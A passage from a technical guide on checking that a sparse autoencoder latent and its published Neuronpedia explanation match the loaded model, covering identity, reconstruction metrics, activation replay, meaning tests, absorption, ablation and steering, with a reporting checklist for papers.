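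| Replay | The texts stored for one latent | Wrong page, index or variant | An explanation that was wrong from the start |
| Meaning | A few hundred labelled texts | Labels that are too broad or too narrow, splitting, absorption | Other features mixed into the decoder direction |
| Effect | Repeated model runs with the latent changed | A latent whose contribution doesn't fit its label | Effects on kinds of prompt that nobody tried |

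### Identity

Neuronpedia lists the full path "google/gemma-scope-9b-pt-res/layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_68" on its page for latent 12195, the "different" latent from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The path identifies the repository, layer, width and L0, and "pt" means the SAE is for the base model. The page also gives the hook name, "blocks.20.hook_resid_post". A hook is a point where software reads a model's activations, and this one is in the residual stream after block 20, counting from 0. The path omits the repository's revision, so the user also needs to record the commit (the code that identifies one state of the files) on the day of the download.

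SAELens' *Usage Guide* shows how to print a loaded SAE's hook name, model name, context size and dimensions, which should match those on the explanation's page. If the code loads a "canonical" SAE, the user also has to look up which folder that name currently points to.

Some fields on the page are unreliable. The page lists "relu" for a JumpReLU SAE and gives the Pile as the training data, whereas Lieberum and colleagues trained on text like that used for Gemma 1 and describe the Pile as a different dataset. If the path and hook name agree, a mismatch in one of these fields is no reason to reject the SAE.

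Even when the settings match, the code may feed the SAE the wrong activations. The SAEs in both Gemma Scope releases take raw activations, but TransformerLens, a popular library for reading activations, alters them by default. SAELens warns that this may break an SAE and recommends loading the model with "from_pretrained_no_processing". Other releases expect altered activations. The model card *olmo 3 7b think saes* lists two SAEs for layer 15, both with 163,840 latents and k = 64, whose names differ only in the last word. The one ending in "raw" takes raw activations, and the one ending in "layernorm" needs software to normalize each activation first.

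The beginning-of-text token has to be in the model's input, because later tokens' activations depend on it. But it should stay out of any average, because Gemma Scope's developers left it out when training the autoencoders. The SAELens guide is inconsistent about this, averaging L0 over every position in one example and skipping the first position in another.

### Behaviour

The next check is to run the model and the SAE on ordinary text and compare three numbers with published ones: L0, FVU, and the added loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. For the 16k SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives these values:

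| Measure | Published value |
|---|---|
| L0 | 80.47 |
| Explained variance | 0.75 (an FVU of 0.25) |
| Average length of the activation vector | 149 |
| Average length of the reconstruction | 138 |
| Prediction loss without the SAE | 2.94 |
| Prediction loss with the SAE | 3.05 |
| Prediction loss with the activation set to zero | 12.44 |

Two of these are useful before the SAE runs. If the average length of the activations on similar text is far from 149, the code is reading the wrong layer or has altered the activations. If the model's own loss is far from 2.94, the problem is in the model, the tokenizer or the choice of text.

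The added loss is 3.05 − 2.94, or 0.11. Many evaluations report a "loss recovered" score instead, which Karvonen and colleagues define as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H* is the loss with the SAE, H_orig the loss without it, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. Here it is (3.05 − 12.44)/(2.94 − 12.44), or 0.99. This score is a poor alarm. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost anything looks good beside it, and if a mistake in the code doubled the added loss to 0.22, the score would only fall to 0.98.

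The comparison is fair only if the texts are similar in length and kind. The page lists 4,096,000 tokens for L0 and 409,600 for reconstruction, which match the 32,000 and 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens that Karvonen and colleagues took from a collection of web pages. Lieberum and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens. They found that reconstruction error in the residual stream starts near zero, climbs quickly over the first few tokens and then rises more slowly, so an SAE will look better on short prompts than on long documents. Of the parts of the Pile they tried, their SAEs added the least loss on a set of mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. Someone who works with French legal text should therefore reproduce the published values on English web text before measuring on their own text.

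Estimating L0 takes far fewer than four million tokens. If the number of active latents had a standard deviation of 40 across tokens, 10,000 independent tokens would give L0 to within about one latent. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so it is better to sample tokens from many short texts than from one long one.

That precision is enough to identify the folder, because each L0 in the Gemma Scope folders listed earlier is 1.7 to 1.9 times the one below it. If the measured L0 is off by 10%, the difference probably comes from the text used. If it is off by more than about 30%, it is as close to a neighbouring folder's L0 as to the right one. A base SAE's L0 can rise by about 30% on a chat model even when the folder is right, so the user should measure it on the base model first.

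If L0 is far too high but the strongest latents look sensible, the thresholds are probably missing or the L0 average includes the first token, which activated thousands of latents in the earlier forum example. If L0, FVU and added loss are all bad, the cause is more likely to be wrong scaling or the wrong layer. Good values on all three mean the SAE suits these activations, but they don't test any explanation.

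### Replaying the dashboard

A dashboard stores texts along with how strongly the latent activated on each one. If the loaded latent is the documented one, it should activate with the same strength on each text. Unlike the earlier checks, this comparison tests the latent's index as well as the SAE.

The first version of the check compares the tokens a latent promotes and requires no input text. The page for latent 12195 lists the tokens it promotes most, starting with " different" (0.68), its Chinese translation (0.60) and " distintos" (0.59). Multiplying the loaded latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix should give the same tokens in nearly the same order. (SAELens stores decoder directions as the rows of W_dec, not as columns as in this report's formulas.) The list for latent 7260 starts with "altogether" and "entirely", so this test quickly distinguishes the two latents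 despite their similar explanations. It can't detect a fault in the encoder or the thresholds because it doesn't use them.

For the full version, the user needs the stored texts. According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, the site's public API gives access to all of its data, including explanations and activations. Complete downloads exist for some SAEs, and staff can usually prepare others within 48 hours. For a single latent, inserting "/api/feature/" after the site's name in the page's URL returns the page's data in machine-readable form. Neuronpedia also has a Python library, which identifies a latent by three parts, such as "gemma-2-2b", "3-gemmascope-att-16k" and "4232". None of these parts contains the L0, so it is worth saving the configuration path with the data.

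The user then runs each stored text through the model, with the opening marker in front, applies the encoder, and compares the latent's strength with the stored value token by token. A correlation alone isn't enough, because it ignores scale. Suppose the code makes every activation c times too large. A latent with encoder bias b and stored strength z then fires at

c·z + (1 − c)·b

as long as it stays above its threshold. With c = 1.5 and b = −2, stored strengths of 4 and 10 come out as 7 and 16. The points lie on a perfect line and the correlation is 1, but the slope is 1.5. Plotting the new strengths against the stored ones shows this at once, along with several other faults.

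| What the comparison looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Equal, apart from rounding | The right latent and the right code |
| Equal where the dashboard shows firing, with extra weak firings elsewhere | Missing thresholds |
| A straight line with a slope other than 1 | Wrong scaling |
| The right values, one token early or late | A special token that one side counted and the other didn't |
| Good agreement late in each text, poor agreement at the start | Text that the stored excerpt has cut off |
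| Agreement on some texts, silence on others | A related latent in another variant |
| No relation | Wrong index, variant or layer, or no opening marker |

Some disagreement between recomputed and stored activations is normal. The dashboards for these SAEs use prompts of 128 tokens, and if the stored text is only part of a prompt, the model runs without the words that came before it. Chen's recomputed GPT-2 activations didn't match the stored ones perfectly, even with the opening marker.

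Rounding can also change whether a latent fires. Many people run models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Lieberum and colleagues found that using it made a negligible difference to L0 and added loss, but those are averages and can hide changes in single latents. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 5, lowering its pre-activation from 5.01 to 4.99 drops its strength from 5.01 to zero. A few weak firings may therefore appear or vanish, but strong ones should hardly change, so rounding doesn't explain strong firings that vanish.

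Stored texts mainly cover what a latent responds to most, but a user can also test new sentences. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says that visitors can test latents on their own text without any setup. Because the site runs the documented SAE, a user can enter a sentence there, run the same sentence locally, and compare the results directly. The launch post *Announcing Neuronpedia* warns that top examples can mislead and calls testing a latent on new text crucial for checking one's understanding of it.

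### Testing the meaning on new text

A successful replay shows that the page describes the loaded latent, but the explanation on the page may still be wrong. The published scores are little help in checking it. The layer 12 SAE above has an average explanation score of 0.83, but that average covers 1,000 latents, and each latent's score is based on only four activating texts and ten random ones.

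A test this small is also unlikely to reveal absorption. If a "starts with S" latent misses an arbitrary 5% of S words, as in an example from Karvonen and colleagues, four randomly chosen S words would include a missed one only 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The test is even less likely to include one because it picks its four examples from texts on which the latent fires.

A better test uses both the explanation and the latent to choose texts. The user first collects texts that fit the explanation, and near misses that resemble them but don't fit, and counts how many of each activate the latent. For "mentions of dogs", near misses might include wolves, cats, hot dogs and the word "dogged". This step finds texts that fit but don't activate the latent. The user then runs a large corpus through the model and autoencoder, samples activations evenly from weak to strong, and asks a person or a judge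 model whether each text fits the explanation. This finds activations that the explanation doesn't cover, such as a dog latent firing weakly on horses.

To avoid bias, whoever labels the texts should do so before seeing any activations. Matching texts and near misses should be about equally long, because a longer text has more tokens on which the latent could fire. The user should also decide in advance what counts as firing, since a stricter rule than SAEBench's 1% cut-off would lower recall for any latent that often fires weakly.

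#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user wants to reuse the explanation "mentions of dogs" from one variant (the documented SAE) in another (the loaded SAE). The user has found a latent in the loaded SAE that seems to correspond. The test set has 200 texts that mention dogs and 200 near misses.

| | Fires on matching texts | Recall (95% interval) | Fires on near misses |
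|---|---|---|---|
| Documented latent | 180 of 200 | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 10 of 200 |
| Loaded latent | 110 of 200 | 0.55 ± 0.07 | 4 of 200 |
| An unrelated latent, for comparison | 2 of 200 | 0.01 | 3 of 200 |

The intervals come from the usual formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The drop in recall is far too large to be chance. The fall in false alarms from 10 to 4 could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that the loaded latent is more precise.

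Low recall with few false alarms suggests splitting or absorption, where the loaded latent still responds to dogs but other latents fire in its place in some cases. An unrelated latent would fire about equally rarely on both sets, which would be a reason to return to the identity check.

Because both latents saw the same texts, the user can also count how often they agree.

| Matching texts | Loaded latent fires | Loaded latent doesn't fire |
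|---|---|---|
| Documented latent fires | 108 | 72 |
| Documented latent doesn't fire | 2 | 18 |

If the two latents fired independently, they would both fire on about 99 texts (0.90 × 0.55 × 200). They actually both fire on 108, close to the maximum of 110, so the documented latent also fires on almost all the texts where the loaded one does.

The 72 texts in the upper right corner show what went wrong. If the loaded latent's pre-activations on them are just below its threshold, the variant may be sparser and have lost the latent's weak firings. If they are far below, another latent has probably taken over. Absorption is then more likely if the misses are of a few specific kinds, such as texts that name a breed. If the 110 hits are all of one narrow kind, such as texts about pet dogs, the old latent has probably split.

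To find the latents that took over, the user can search the loaded SAE for those that fire on the 72 texts but not on the near misses. Some of the 16,384 candidates will fit by chance, so it is safer to search on 36 of the texts and confirm on the other 36.

SAEBench includes a measure of how much such latents contribute. It starts from a direction p that represents the concept, takes each latent's strength times the overlap between its decoder direction and p, and calculates

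absorption = (contribution of the absorbing latents) / (contribution of the absorbing latents + contribution of the main latents)

Suppose the dog latent fires weakly on a text about a labrador and contributes 1.2 along p, while a "labrador" latent fires at 12 and has a cosine of 0.4 with p, so it contributes 4.8. The absorption is then 4.8/(1.2 + 4.8), or 0.8. Unlike the original test by Chanin and colleagues, this measure counts partial absorption and absorption shared by several latents. Karvonen and colleagues obtain p from a classifier trained on labelled words. Using the documented latent's decoder direction instead is quicker, but any other features mixed into that direction will distort the result.

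### Testing the effect

A user who only wants to find texts about dogs can stop at the previous check. A user who wants to steer the model, or to claim that the model uses a latent, also needs to run an intervention.

Ablation sets the latent to zero wherever it fires. Done carelessly, it also replaces the real activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and the damage from that can be larger than the effect of one latent. The remedy is to add the reconstruction error back. If latent i has strength fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the model then receives

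(x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) + (x − x̂) = x − fᵢdᵢ

which differs from the original activation x only by the latent's own contribution. SAELens does this when the user turns on its error term. Its example for NNsight, another library for changing activations, decodes the altered latents without adding the error back, so someone who copies that code measures both effects together.

The user should write down the expected result before running anything. For the dog latent, removing it should make dog-related words less likely at the positions where it fires and leave the probabilities of unrelated words almost unchanged. Removing a random direction of the same length at the same positions gives a baseline. Testing directly for side effects also helps. The RAVEL evaluation does this by changing latents so that a model's outputs place Paris in Japan, then checking whether they still give French as the language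 spoken there.

If ablating a latent has no effect, its explanation may still be right, because other latents may carry the same concept. Karvonen and colleagues regard ablation as a stronger test than steering because steering one latent can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, while ablation removes the concept only if the user has found all of them. In a wide SAE with many split latents, the user may need to ablate a whole group.

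For steering, Wang and colleagues replace the activation x with

x + α·m·d

where d is the decoder direction, m a reference strength such as the latent's highest activation, and α a factor. The value of m differs between variants, so the same α can be a gentle push in one and a violent one in another. They tried six factors for each latent, chose the best on five instructions and measured the result on five others. Without separate instructions, trying six factors and reporting the best would make every latent look more effective than it is.

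#### Evidence that firing and effect come apart

The "short" latent from earlier is a clear case, since nobody would guess its effect on spelling answers from its label.

The test that Wang and colleagues used to select latents for steering gives broader evidence. Their measure of the model's confidence is the average

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

over the k most likely tokens. For most latents in all three models, amplifying the latent changed C very little. Many latents that fire on recognizable text therefore barely affect the next token, at least at the strength they used. The measurement takes only two runs of the model, which makes it a cheap way to decide whether an effect test is worth doing. It doesn't tell the user whether the change fits the explanation.

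Wang and colleagues found only a weak link overall between explanation scores and steering scores, and it varied with the type of SAE. The correlation was 0.42 for JumpReLU SAEs and −0.20 for gated SAEs, an older type with a separate part that determines which latents fire, although the negative value could be due to chance. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a particular latent with a good explanation will steer well. Wang and colleagues also cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that many latents can't steer a model at all.

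### What to do after a failed check

The easiest response is to load the documented variant. If the project doesn't depend on a particular width or L0, this makes the existing explanation usable at once, and replay can confirm it within minutes. Loading that variant doesn't help if replay succeeded but the meaning test failed, because the explanation is then wrong even for the latent it was written for.

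A user who needs the other variant can look for a counterpart by decoder direction. Neuronpedia's dashboards have a panel for the latents with the highest cosine similarity, and the site's *Inference Server* includes functions that return a latent's vector and its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine. The nearest neighbour is only a candidate and still has to go through the meaning test, because in the worked example it could easily have been a latent with a recall of 0.55.

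If the purpose is steering, the user should also compare the two latents' effects on the same texts. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents with perpendicular decoder directions can have the same effect, because later layers may treat both directions alike. A search by cosine similarity between decoder directions would miss such a counterpart.

If no candidate passes, the user needs a new explanation. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is less than a cent per latent. Most of the work is in collecting good examples. The explainer's input should include weak firings and near misses as well as top examples, and the final test has to use new texts. In the dog example, a new explanation might read "dogs, except where the text names a breed", and the user would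 need new texts about labradors to test the exception.

### What a paper should report

A reader can repeat these checks only if the paper identifies the SAE and the code used with it. A complete record for latent 12195 would look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 9B, base version |
| SAE | google/gemma-scope-9b-pt-res/layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_68 |
| Revision | The repository's commit and the date of the download |
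| Position in the model | blocks.20.hook_resid_post |
| Latent | 12195 of 16,384 |
| Input | Raw activations, with the opening marker in the text but left out of averages |
| Software | Library versions, the call that loaded the model, and the number format |
| Behaviour on the paper's own text | L0, FVU and added loss, beside the published values |
| Explanation | The exact wording, the model that wrote it (GPT-4o mini), the method and the date |
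| Meaning test | How the authors chose the texts, and the counts for matching texts and near misses |
| Intervention | The formula, the strength in absolute units, and whether the error term was on |

The record should include library versions because loading code changes. In the example that McDougall and colleagues give for Gemma Scope 2, the SAELens loading function returns an SAE, its settings and its sparsity. In the current guide, it returns only the SAE, and the old behaviour is now in a function with a different name.

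The record should also include the number of prompts in the dashboard's text collection, because it differs between models. The page for latent 12195 uses 24,576 prompts, while Neuronpedia used 36,864 of the same length for layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B. The second collection is 50% larger, so a latent's top examples from it will tend to have somewhat stronger activations and perhaps be more alike.

Raw counts are more useful than a single score because a reader can use them to calculate recall, the false-alarm rate and confidence intervals, and to estimate precision for a text collection in which dogs are rare. A reader can do this with "110 of 200 and 4 of 200" but not with a detection score of 0.77.

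Researchers who train their own SAEs can also publish what others need for a replay. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes tools for exporting activations, explanations and metadata, which others can load into a local copy of the site. Even without those tools, researchers could include an appendix with twenty short texts and the latent's strength at every token. Readers could then check a loaded latent against those values even after the dashboard had changed.
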